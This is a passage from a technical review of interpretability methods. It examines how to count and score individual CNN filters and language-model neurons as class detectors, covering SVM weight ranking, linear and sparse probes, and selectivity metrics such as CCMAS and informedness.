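A count of 40 means that one particular set of 40 filters is enough. A smaller set might also be enough, because the researchers tried only one set of each size. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose ten filters out of 256, and *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) points out that finding the best choice is NP-hard (no known method solves such problems efficiently in every case). Researchers therefore have to take a shortcut, such as ranking filters by weight, which has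 several weaknesses.

The most important problem concerns duplicate filters. If two filters always give the same response, the SVM's score depends only on the sum of their weights. The regularization splits that sum evenly, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. A filter that would have a weight of 0.8 on its own might therefore have about 0.4 if it had a copy, and a less useful filter with a weight of 0.5 would outrank both. With ten copies, each would get about 0.08, and dozens of weaker filters could rank above them, even though any one of the ten would be enough alone. The method can thus give a high count when several interchangeable units represent each thing, which is the arrangement that most theories of local coding assume.

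Weights also depend on the scale of the responses. A filter whose responses are ten times as large has the same effect with a tenth of the weight, so it ranks lower unless the researcher first puts all filters' responses on the same scale. The description of the experiment doesn't include this step.

A filter can even earn a large weight without carrying any information about the class. If filter A responds to cats and also to bright pictures, while filter B responds only to brightness, subtracting B from A isolates the cats. The SVM therefore gives B a large negative weight, although B alone is useless for finding cats. Brain researchers face the same problem when they train classifiers on recordings of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) contrasts a surgeon, who must know where a brain function originates, with someone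 who only wants to decode a patient's mental state. A classifier's weights are suitable for decoding but can mislead the surgeon about where the function originates.

Better selection can make a large difference. In *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification Using Support Vector Machines*, Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) repeatedly removed the features with the smallest weights and retrained the SVM. If one of two duplicate features is removed, retraining shifts its weight to the other, which then ranks higher. With four genes, their method identified colon cancer with 98% accuracy, against 86% for a baseline method. Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, ranked the filters once and kept that order.

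Antverg and Belinkov compared ways of ranking neurons in a language model with 768 neurons per layer. One method ranked neurons by their weights in a linear classifier. Another added neurons greedily, choosing at each step the one that most helped a different kind of classifier. For small sets, the linear classifier was more accurate with the greedily chosen neurons than with those it had given the largest weights. In some tests, one classifier did better with randomly ranked neurons than another did with its own top-ranked neurons. The accuracy of a subset therefore depends on both the classifier and the ranking, and a researcher has to vary them separately to know which is responsible.

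The true numbers for conv-5 may therefore be lower than those in the table, though the experiment can't show by how much. The small counts are safer evidence than the large ones. Two filters give half the performance for cats however they were chosen, but the count of 100 for sofas may partly reflect a poor ranking of the filters.

### What would random filters do?

The experiment also didn't compare the top 40 filters with 40 picked at random. If the random filters did nearly as well, the top-ranked ones would not be special. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested random subsets in newer image networks. They trained linear classifiers on randomly chosen units from the last hidden layer, using five random subsets of each size. In ResNet50, a convolutional network with 2,048 units in that layer, a random fifth of the units came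 within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a ten-class task. The results varied little from one subset to the next.

The number of units needed depended on the task. In the smaller ResNet18, with 512 units, a random tenth of the layer (about 51 units) reached 90% of the full layer's accuracy at telling 37 breeds of pets apart. Reaching the same mark for 102 kinds of flowers took half the layer. These accuracies cover all classes at once and come from a layer closer to the output than conv-5, so they can't be compared directly with the AP counts. But 40 out of 256 filters is about 16% of a layer, and random sets of roughly that share did well in several of these networks. It is quite possible that many different sets of 40 conv-5 filters would have passed the 90% mark.

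This kind of redundancy is evidence that class information is spread out, since almost any large enough sample of units contains it. But the layer could still have a good single-filter detector. For example, it could contain one excellent cat filter and 255 others that jointly identify cats without it.

### Do different classes use different filters?

To find out how many classes use the same filter, Agrawal and colleagues selected the 50 filters with the largest absolute weights for each class. They then measured what share of these filters each pair of classes had in common. Two random sets of 50 from 256 filters would have a share of 50/256, or 0.195, in common on average. Agrawal and colleagues found little overlap, with somewhat more between related classes, and saw this as a further sign of a distributed code.

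That inference is doubtful. In a distributed code, each unit helps represent many things, so we would expect classes to share filters. Separate sets of filters for separate classes would fit a local code with spare copies of each filter at least as well as a distributed one.

In any case, simple counting leaves little room for separate sets. Twenty classes with 50 places each make 1,000 places for 256 filters, so each filter belongs to 3.9 sets on average. At most five sets of 50 could avoid sharing altogether. The overlap is lowest if the places are spread as evenly as possible, with 232 filters in four sets each and 24 filters in three. A filter in four sets is common to six pairs of classes, and a filter in three sets to three pairs. This gives 232 × 6 + 24 × 3 = 1,464 shared places over the 190 pairs of classes, or an average overlap of

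1,464 / (190 × 50) = 0.154.

No arrangement can have a lower average. Random sets average 0.195, so the test could hardly have detected separate sets even if they existed.

The fixed set size of 50 causes much of the trouble. Suppose conv-5 had one perfect detector for each class and 236 useless filters. Each class would still get a set of 50, mostly useless filters in an arbitrary order, and the overlap between sets would be close to chance. Using absolute weights adds to the problem. A wheel filter may get a large negative weight for cats, because wheels are good evidence that a box does not show a cat, and it would then count as a cat filter.

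An overlap well above chance is easier to interpret. Antverg and Belinkov compared the 100 most important neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French, ranking neurons by how much their average response differed between singular and plural. The two languages shared 70 neurons, whereas two random sets of 100 out of 768 would share about 13 on average.

### Why a classifier on the whole layer cannot decide

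A single classifier trained on all 256 filters would perform the same whether the layer contained one perfect detector per class or none, so training one doesn't avoid the problems of ranking. The table shows a one-hot code for four classes and the same code after a rotation in its four-dimensional response space.

| Picture | One-hot code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
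| Dog | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ½, −½, ½, −½ |
| Car | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −½, −½ |
| Bus | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ½, −½, −½, ½ |

In the one-hot code, the first unit detects cats perfectly and has an AP of 1. In the rotated code, no unit separates cats from everything else. The second unit, for example, gives ½ for both cats and cars, so if all classes are equally common its precision for cats is at best 0.5. Yet a linear classifier recognizes cats equally well in both codes. With the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) in the first code, or (½, ½, ½, ½) in the second, it gives cats a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. (Real filter responses are never negative after rectification, but a linear classifier does not depend on that.)

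The same holds for any rotation R. Rotating both the responses and the weights leaves the score unchanged, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. It also leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so the L2 penalty is the same. Every classifier for the original responses therefore has a counterpart for the rotated ones with the same scores and penalty, and training on the rotated responses finds the counterpart of the original solution. Ng (2004) proved this for L2-regularized logistic regression in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, and listed linear SVMs among the other methods with the same property.

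The "complete performance" of conv-5, which is the accuracy of the full classifier, therefore describes the layer as a whole and contains no information about single filters. Only the later steps of the experiment depend on the individual filters, because dropping one filter is not the same as dropping one rotated direction. In the example, a single unit is enough to recognize cats before the rotation but not after it. The number of filters that a class needs is therefore evidence about single filters, despite its faults.

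L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights instead of their squares, also makes a classifier sensitive to single units. The cat weights in the example have an absolute sum of 1 before the rotation and 2 after it, so L1 favors solutions that use few units. Ng also showed that this can affect accuracy. In one experiment with 100 training examples, a single input feature determined the label, apart from some random noise. As he added irrelevant features, up to 1,000 in total, the error of L2-regularized logistic regression rose toward 50%, the rate for random guessing, while the error with L1 stayed low. So with few training pictures, a classifier on a whole layer could miss even an excellent detector. This is less of a concern for conv-5, which has 256 filters and more than 12,000 training boxes.

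A separate question is whether the filters of a real network describe it better than rotated directions do. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that single axes in language models carry information that a rotation-invariant analysis cannot recover.

### What a successful probe shows

A linear classifier trained on a network's internal responses, without changing the network, is now usually called a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet50, the error rate of their probes for the ImageNet classes fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they tested.

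The network computes every layer from the pixels, so later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels do. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same photograph written as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information, but a person reading it would not recognize the lion quickly. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the class, not whether the information is present.

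A probe can score highly without any training of the network it reads. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe error fell from 8% on the input to 2% after layers with purely random weights. Finding out what training contributed to a probe's success therefore requires running the same probe on an untrained network. In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues compared early and late training instead. A classifier on conv-5 responses to whole photographs had an mAP of 33.0 after 5,000 steps of ImageNet training and 65.6 after 305,000. They did not repeat the filter counts at these stages, so we don't know whether training makes the code more or less concentrated.

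A probe may also succeed by memorizing its task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using a language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing the words' labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to how selectively a filter responds.

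| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more complex one could have reached most of that accuracy by memorizing. The comparison favors linear probes, though the linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on random labels is still substantial. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the remedy when a probe's accuracy may come from its own capacity. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task is not much like natural language.

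Control tasks do not transfer directly to photographs, because photographs do not recur the way words do, and a probe could not predict random labels for new ones. One could instead give a random label to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and test how well a probe learns the resulting groups. If 40 conv-5 filters were enough for an arbitrary group of teapots, beagles and trucks, it would be less remarkable that 40 are enough for birds.

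Even a probe that passes such tests shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) traces this objection, along with the ones about baselines and capacity, through a series of papers up to a 2022 review by Belinkov. Antverg and Belinkov tested the point on single neurons by shifting the responses of the top-ranked ones and checking whether the language model's output changed in the right way, for example from "makes" to "made". Of the three rankings, the one by differences in average response usually did worst at choosing neurons for a probe, but in most cases it was the best at finding neurons that changed the output. The neurons from which a probe can best read a property are not always the ones the model relies on. Likewise, the top 40 filters for a PASCAL class may not be the ones the network relies on.

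### Counting filters for a thousand concepts

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) extended the top-k method from 20 classes to more than a thousand concepts. They used AlexNet and BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 pictures with labels for objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and colors. As in the 2014 experiment, they trained a linear classifier on all filters, kept the filters with the largest absolute weights and trained again on only those. They did this for both classification (deciding whether a picture contained the concept) and segmentation (marking the pixels that belonged to it).

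| Task | Concepts | Conv-5 filters at which average performance levels off or peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Scenes | About 15 |
| Classification | Most other categories | Up to 50 |
| Segmentation | Parts and materials | 8 |
| Segmentation | Objects | 16 |
| Segmentation | Colors | 128 |

For classification, Fong and Vedaldi tested on equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept, which removes the advantage of common classes. Their filter counts are still of the same order as those from 2014. The counts are also upper limits for the same reasons, and because they are averages, they can hide individual concepts that need only one filter. For parts and materials, performance fell with more than eight filters. Extra filters cannot remove information, and Fong and Vedaldi attribute the fall to unstable training, so the figure of eight reflects the difficulty of the task as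 well as how the network encodes the concepts.

The number of filters a classifier needs for a concept thus depends on the task, so no fixed number of filters "encodes" the concept. Deciding whether a picture contains a dog may take 50 filters, while outlining the dog takes 16.

Fong and Vedaldi also compared the full combination with the best single filter. In conv-5, the combination did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts in classification and 75.7% in segmentation. A combination should do at least as well, because it can give the best filter all the weight. Most of the exceptions were concepts with too little data; in conv-5 classification, 103 of the 133 exceptions had at most 20 training pictures that showed the concept. The size of the gain is more informative. In segmentation, combining filters improved performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels and five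 to six in networks trained without them. This difference suggests that training with labels concentrates concepts in fewer filters.

They found that for 82% of the concepts in conv-5, a filter's positive weight correlated significantly with how well the filter segmented the concept on its own. Weight is therefore a reasonable guide, on average, to which filters are useful, even if duplicate filters and differences in scale distort the ranking.

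To study sharing, they counted how often each filter was the best single filter for a concept. Some were best for 20 or more concepts, and a substantial portion were never best for any. One conv-5 filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the 2014 overlap analysis, this filter might have appeared in all three animals' sets, which would fit the finding that related classes share more filters. The list of concepts determines whether it counts as a torso detector or as one part of a distributed code for cows.

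### Sparse probes

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) improved the search for small sets. They trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the neurons that pass an initial screening. For larger k, they removed neurons in rounds and retrained each time, much as Guyon and colleagues did with genes. This largely avoids the problem with duplicates.

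Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to over 100 features in seven language models. In the early layers, many features required combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things. This is a sign of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. In the middle layers, some features, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have a dedicated neuron. Even so, they wrote that "conclusive statements about monosemanticity remain methodologically out of reach", where monosemanticity means that a neuron responds to exactly one feature.

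One can interpret the errors of a one-neuron probe much as one interprets a filter's precision-recall curve. High precision with low recall may mean that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of French text. A neuron with high recall but low precision may respond to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things.

Another option is to choose units by their effect on the network's output instead of their weight in a separate classifier. Zhang (2026) did this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* for a vision transformer, a newer, non-convolutional image network. For each class, Zhang selected the 50 units in the last block of layers with the largest estimated effect on the network's score for that class, then measured how well each unit alone separated the class from other pictures, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).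 A unit that responds less to the class than to other pictures can do well on this scale, but AP would penalize it. Fine-tuning alone made the selected units worse at separating their classes, although fine-tuning AlexNet on PASCAL had slightly lowered the filter counts.

Other groups apply sparse probes to learned features instead of units. They first train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's responses as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests the best one or five features per class on ImageNet and five other image collections, and scores them by the area under the precision-recall curve. Fixing the number of features in advance avoids an arbitrary 90% mark, and with 1,000 ImageNet classes a random ranking scores only about 0.001, so class prevalence barely inflates the scores. *SPARC* (2025) uses the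 best single feature for each of 432 yes-or-no labeling tasks, and warns that differences in probe loss may not reflect how interpretable the features are.

*Line of Sight* (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to rebuild the directions that represent ImageNet classes inside a model that processes both images and text. Fewer than 100 features gave a good approximation. When the rebuilt directions were used to steer the model's output from one class to another, as few as 20 features worked about as well as the original direction.

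## Why do other detector scores disagree about the same unit?

Scores other than average precision and linear probes can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a unit detects a class. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several scores to thousands of hidden units in AlexNet. One unit looked like an almost perfect detector of monarch butterflies by two of the scores but a poor one by others. Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind have no object detectors in their hidden layers. The scores disagree mostly because they depend on different parts of a unit's ranking of the images. The rarity of monarch images also matters, more than their conclusion allows for.

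### Five scores and what they leave out

In 2015, Zhou and colleagues measured precision in the 60 images that excited a unit most. They asked people what the images had in common and counted the unit as an object detector if more than 75% showed the same kind of thing. Gale and colleagues approximated this with ImageNet's labels, taking the largest share of the 60 images that belonged to one class. Nothing below the 60th image affects the score, so it has the same weakness as a display of the top ten pictures.

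**Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS).** Morcos and colleagues (2018) compared a unit's average response to the images in a class, μ_A, with its average response to all other images, μ_¬A:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A).

A CCMAS of 0.9 means that a unit's average activation for the class is 19 times its average for everything else. The score depends only on these two averages, so very different units can have the same score. A unit that responds to only one monarch image has a CCMAS of 1, and so does a perfect grandmother cell. A unit that gives 0.9 for every monarch and 0.8 for every other image has a CCMAS of only 0.06, even though a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two groups without error. Gale and colleagues illustrated both cases with artificial data.

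A unit passes the **localist selectivity** test if it responds more to every member of a class than to any other image, which is the same as having an AP of 1. Bowers and colleagues found units that pass, including one for the letter "j", in small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) trained to remember several words at once. But in a large photo collection, one mislabeled picture is enough to make a unit fail.

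**Recall at perfect precision** is the share of the class that ranks above the highest-ranked image from any other class. A unit that fails the localist test can still score above 0, but the score depends on the position of a single image. If a unit ranks one moth first and then all 1,241 monarchs in the collection, its recall at perfect precision is 0, while its AP is 0.995. Adding images of other classes can lower the score but never raise it, so scores tend to be lower on large test sets.

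Gale and colleagues scored each unit by its **maximum informedness**, the highest informedness it reaches across all classes and thresholds. Informedness is recall + specificity − 1, where specificity is the share of images outside the class that fall below the threshold. This equals recall minus the false-positive rate. Neither rate depends on how common the class is, so a false-positive rate of 5% lowers the score by 0.05 whether it amounts to five images or 36,000.

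### Thousands of units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. If a unit did not respond to one of the monarch butterfly photographs in this set, the network had recognized the butterfly without it. They examined 233 of the 256 filters in conv-5, 2,738 of the 4,096 units in fc-6 (the first fully connected layer) and 2,239 of the 4,096 in fc-7.

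None of the units was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a monarch unit in fc-7, so at least one image of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did. The same unit had a top-60 precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.90.

CCMAS made units look the most selective. In fc-7, 1,487 units, about two-thirds of those tested, scored above 0.9, while only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had only 11 images of any one class among its top 100, and a unit in fc-6 with a CCMAS of 0.93 had just one.

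High CCMAS scores are possible because many units don't respond to most images. The average response outside a class is then close to zero, so the class needs only a modest average response to produce a high ratio. Several classes can score highly for the same unit. One fc-7 unit had a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%. Across fc-7, the mean score was 0.848 for each unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. A high CCMAS is therefore poor evidence that a unit responds specifically to one class.

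The scores also agreed only loosely on which units were the most selective. Precision correlated with CCMAS at 0.38, and maximum informedness correlated at no more than 0.15 with precision, CCMAS or recall at 95% precision.

### The monarch unit fc6.1199

Gale and colleagues used unit 1199 of fc-6, written fc6.1199, as their main illustration.

| Score | Value for fc6.1199 | Would it pass as a monarch detector? |
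|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 60 | 0.98 | Yes, since the threshold is 0.75 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 | Apparently, though there is no agreed threshold |
| Localist selectivity | Fails | No |
| Recall at perfect precision | Below 0.05 | No |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 | Unclear, since there is no agreed threshold |

Of the 60 images that excite the unit most, 59 show monarchs. Gale and colleagues point out that the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, so recall is only about 0.05. The low recall is less damaging than it sounds because it follows from the choice of cutoff. Even a perfect grandmother cell would have only 60 of the 1,241 monarchs in its top 60, and any unit with high top-60 precision would have almost the same recall.

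The rest of the distribution is better evidence. The unit's responses to monarchs span its whole range, from 0 to 95, with an average of 39. The response was exactly zero for 72 monarchs, or 5.8%, and the sample photographs of these show plainly recognizable monarchs. The unit is clearly not a grandmother cell in the strict sense, but it does respond much more strongly to monarchs than to other images. Its CCMAS of 0.92 means that its average response to monarchs is 24 times its average response to everything else.

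### A false alarm rate above 99%

Another monarch unit had the highest maximum informedness in the study, 0.91. Gale and colleagues report that its false alarm rate at the best threshold was over 99%, and that no unit had a rate below 96%. This sounds as if the units respond to nearly everything.

The "false alarm rate" that Gale and colleagues report is the share of selected images that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. In presenting the result, they explain that over 99% of the images above the threshold are not monarchs. The term usually means the false-positive rate, and the study's method section can be read that way too. But informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, and recall cannot be more than 1, so a unit with an informedness of 0.91 has a false-positive rate of at most 9%.

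Precision depends heavily on prevalence, and only one image in 581 is a monarch. If the unit finds every monarch and has a false-positive rate of 9%, it selects

1,241 monarchs and 0.09 × 720,295 ≈ 64,800 other images.

About 98% of the selected images are then wrong. In a collection where half the images were monarchs, the same unit at the same threshold would be wrong about only 8% of its selections. (The 98% is also the highest value compatible with an informedness of 0.91, so the reported figure of over 99% must be slightly off.)

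The unit ranks the images well. Its informedness of 0.91 means that a randomly chosen monarch excites it more than a randomly chosen image of something else at least 91% of the time. But a unit with a recall of 0.9 would need a false-positive rate below about 0.16% to select more monarchs than other images in this collection.

The scores disagree partly because the threshold and the error rate rest on different assumptions. Maximizing informedness gives the same weight to 1% of the monarchs, about 12 images, as to 1% of everything else, about 7,200 images. It therefore tends to favor a low threshold that catches most of the monarchs but also lets in thousands of false alarms. Counting those false alarms as a share of the selected images then penalizes the unit for a threshold that no one who cared about false alarms would choose. For fc6.1199, the share of wrong images is again supposedly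 above 99% at the threshold with the highest informedness, but it is 2% in the top 60. If every unit scores between 96% and 100%, the measure can hardly distinguish good units from bad ones.

### How much of the verdict survives?

The finding that AlexNet has no grandmother cells does not depend on the false alarm rates, because a localist unit would have had no false alarms at any prevalence, and none of the tested units was localist. The broader claim, that no hidden unit is an object detector, depends on what "object detector" means. Gale and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "in the end, this is a terminological point". One could reserve the term for units that never make a mistake, or require only that some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They allow that an even lower standard might be defensible, but consider 8% recall at perfect precision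 too low.

A unit meets the intermediate standard if its recall and precision are both above 0.5 at the same threshold. None of the scores in the study measures this directly. Top-60 precision and recall at perfect precision describe the far left of the precision-recall curve, while maximum informedness usually occurs at a point far to the right. A full curve like those Agrawal and colleagues plotted would show the points in between.

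An earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), also scored the output layer, where each unit has a class by design. Before the final step of the network, these units had an average recall at perfect precision of only about 5%. One of the best, the unit for goldfinches, reached 8.4%. The best hidden unit scored 8%, above the output average, so rejecting it as a detector because of that score would mean rejecting most of the output layer too.

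The final step, softmax, turns the 1,000 outputs into probabilities by comparing them with one another. It raised the average to about 80%. So even in the output layer, one unit's response identifies a class much less reliably than comparing that unit with all the others does. The 2019 paper described recall at perfect precision as too narrow a measure, because almost all goldfinch images activated the goldfinch unit more than most other images did.

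In two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, Gale and colleagues also examined 49 units that other researchers had labeled bus detectors by comparing the units' activation maps with hand-marked regions. No unit had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, and several had none. Buses made up 300 of the 100,000 test images, so 58 in the top 100 is nearly 200 times the number expected by chance. The best of these units do prefer buses, but all 49 would fail the 75% standard of 2015.

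### Images made to excite a unit

People have also called a unit a detector because an artificial image that excites it looks like an object. Gale and colleagues ran the first quantitative test of such images. For each unit, they used an image-generating network to make a grid of 100 pictures that excited it strongly. Five or six of the 333 volunteers looked at each grid, decided whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they did.

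| Layer | Units tested | Units for which at least 80% of viewers saw a common object | Of those, share where the name matched the class of the unit's top image |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv-5 | 256 | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc-6 | 2,048 | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output | 995 | 59.3% | 95% |

Every output unit has a class, but viewers agreed on an object for only 59% of them, so the test misses many genuine class units. The gap between 59% and 4% is still very large, though it may partly reflect the instructions, which told volunteers to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a color, shape or texture. A filter for stripes would therefore count as uninterpretable.

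The images could also conflict with the other scores. One conv-5 filter produced images that everyone saw as dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

### Two sanity checks for scores

No one knows what most hidden units represent, so it is hard to say which score is right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, avoided this problem by testing the scores themselves. They reasoned that if a label describes a unit well, damaging the label should lower the score, and they checked whether it did for 18 scores.

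The **missing labels test** randomly removed about half of the positive labels, so half the monarchs no longer counted as monarchs. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The **extra labels test** added positive labels to random images until there were about twice as many. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. A score passed if it dropped noticeably for more than 90% of units in each test, both for real units and for simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

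Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's response as the truth and the label as the prediction, which swaps the names "precision" and "recall". The table uses the usual names and shows how often the score dropped for real units in image and language models.

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision among the top images | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
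| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Average of recall and specificity | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails |
| Difference between average responses | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Precision doesn't penalize a label for being too broad, because broadening a label never makes a correct top image wrong. If a unit responds only to pets, all its top images show pets, but they also all show animals, so "animal" gets a perfect score too. Recall, by contrast, doesn't penalize a label for being too narrow. If the unit responds to every dog, "dog" gets a perfect score even though the unit also responds to cats.

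The average of recall and specificity is informedness on a different scale, and it fails when the class is rare because many false alarms barely change it. Suppose a unit responds to all 1,241 monarch images and to nothing else, and 620 of those images then lose their labels. The unit still responds to every labeled monarch, so its recall remains 1. The 620 unlabeled monarchs now count as false alarms, but among more than 720,000 other images they raise the false-positive rate to only 0.09%. Informedness falls from 1 to 0.999, while precision at the same threshold falls from 1 to 0.5. CCMAS was not among the 18 scores, but for a unit that gives 1 for monarchs and 0 for everything else, removing the same labels would lower it only to 0.998.

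AP did well on real units and failed only in a simulation where the concept covered half of all images. Doubling the labels then makes nearly every image a member of the class, so any ranking of the images gets an almost perfect AP. For a perfect unit with only two levels of response, doubling the labels lowers AP by 0.5 − p, where p is the original prevalence. The drop is 0.47 for cats in PASCAL VOC and 0.12 for people, so the problem would not affect the 20 classes that Agrawal and colleagues used. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend caution with AP if some concepts may be extremely common.

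AP did less well in another comparison, which used units with known concepts, mostly output units. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairings above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88, AP 0.69 and top-image precision 0.67. Prevalence may be part of the reason, since a broad concept such as "animal" gives every unit a fairly high AP. This matters more when searching for the concept that best fits a unit than in the 2014 test, which compared 256 filters on the same class and therefore at the same prevalence.

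Their preferred score is the correlation between a unit's responses and the labels over all images. When every image either has the label or lacks it, the correlation is

ρ = (μ_A − μ_¬A) · √(p(1 − p)) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's responses. The formula contains the same difference of averages as CCMAS, but divides it by the spread of the responses and takes prevalence into account. Correlation is therefore no more independent of prevalence than AP is. The imaginary filter with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, if its response is either on or off, has a correlation of 0.49 with a class that makes up 3% of the images, but only 0.11 with one that makes up 0.1%.

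The two tests only rule out scores that cannot distinguish a correct description from one that is much too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both does not make a score good.

### Would another set of images give the same answer?

A score can also mislead because the test set contains too few examples. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a measured score may lie from its true value. For the recall of a unit at a fixed threshold, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

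√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of test images in the class. Only these images count, so a large collection does not help if the class is rare. When a researcher looks for the best match among many concepts, one of them may score well by luck. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues divide δ by the number of concepts. The table applies their formula with δ = 0.05.

| Images in the class | Maximum error for one concept | Maximum error for the best of 1,000 concepts |
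|---|---|---|
| 50 (an ImageNet class in the validation set) | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 358 (cats in PASCAL VOC 2007) | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1,241 (monarchs in the AlexNet study) | 0.04 | 0.07 |

These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. So sampling error is a minor concern for the monarch units but a serious one for studies with 50 images per class. Yan and colleagues did not derive a limit for AP.

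In simulations with a concept present in one image per thousand, recall needed far more images than precision to stabilize. Accuracy, the share of all images that a unit classifies correctly, stabilized fastest, but it can still be uninformative about the unit. It fails both sanity checks, since a unit that never responds classifies about 99.9% of images correctly when the concept is that rare.

Yan and colleagues also propose a test of whether a unit's label is stable. They draw 100 new test sets from the original images, with repetition, and find the best label for each set. They then report the smallest group of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. If the best label is "bus" in 60 sets and "truck" in 40, the group includes both. They can calculate a minimum probability that the group contains the right label under certain assumptions, including that the right label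 was among the candidates. Because all 100 sets come from the same images, the method cannot show how the unit would respond to a different kind of photograph.

### Labels for more than the top images

Many human studies of hidden units still show people only the images that activate a unit most, so in effect they measure precision among those images. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure correlation instead, which requires labels for images across the whole range of responses. They estimated that having three people label every image for one unit and one description would cost about $600.

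The researchers reduced the labeling work by sampling images unevenly. An image was more likely to go to the raters if it strongly excited the unit and an automatic image classifier identified the concept in it. The researchers then weighted each image to correct for its higher or lower chance of selection. This method required about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy.

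Human mistakes also matter more when a concept is rare. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If they had labeled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for a class with 50 members, they would have produced about 6,500 false positives and only about 44 true positives. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely each image was to show the concept.

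*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares five programs that write descriptions of units, using 100 units from each of two image networks. In the published version, even the best program's descriptions reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Programs based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the images that activated each unit most and produced descriptions that were too specific.

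A correlation of 0.2 does not by itself show that the units are poor detectors. For a concept as rare as a single ImageNet class, the imaginary filter's correlation is only 0.11, even though it finds 80% of its class. Mistakes by the raters may also lower the units' correlation. But in an automated comparison on ResNet50, one program's average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could describe a unit as a weighted sum of about four concepts instead of one. Any longer description should fit somewhat better, but a gain this large suggests that a single class label often leaves out much of what a unit responds to.

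## What might a filter detect if not a labelled class?

These scores measure how well a unit's responses match labels that a researcher has chosen. A filter with a low AP for each of the 20 PASCAL classes is not a detector for any of them, but it may still respond reliably to something that the collection doesn't label, such as one view of a bus, a wheel or a striped texture. Researchers who tried other labels found many filters that matched those labels better, although the match is often much looser than a name like "wheel detector" suggests.

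### Two filters for buses

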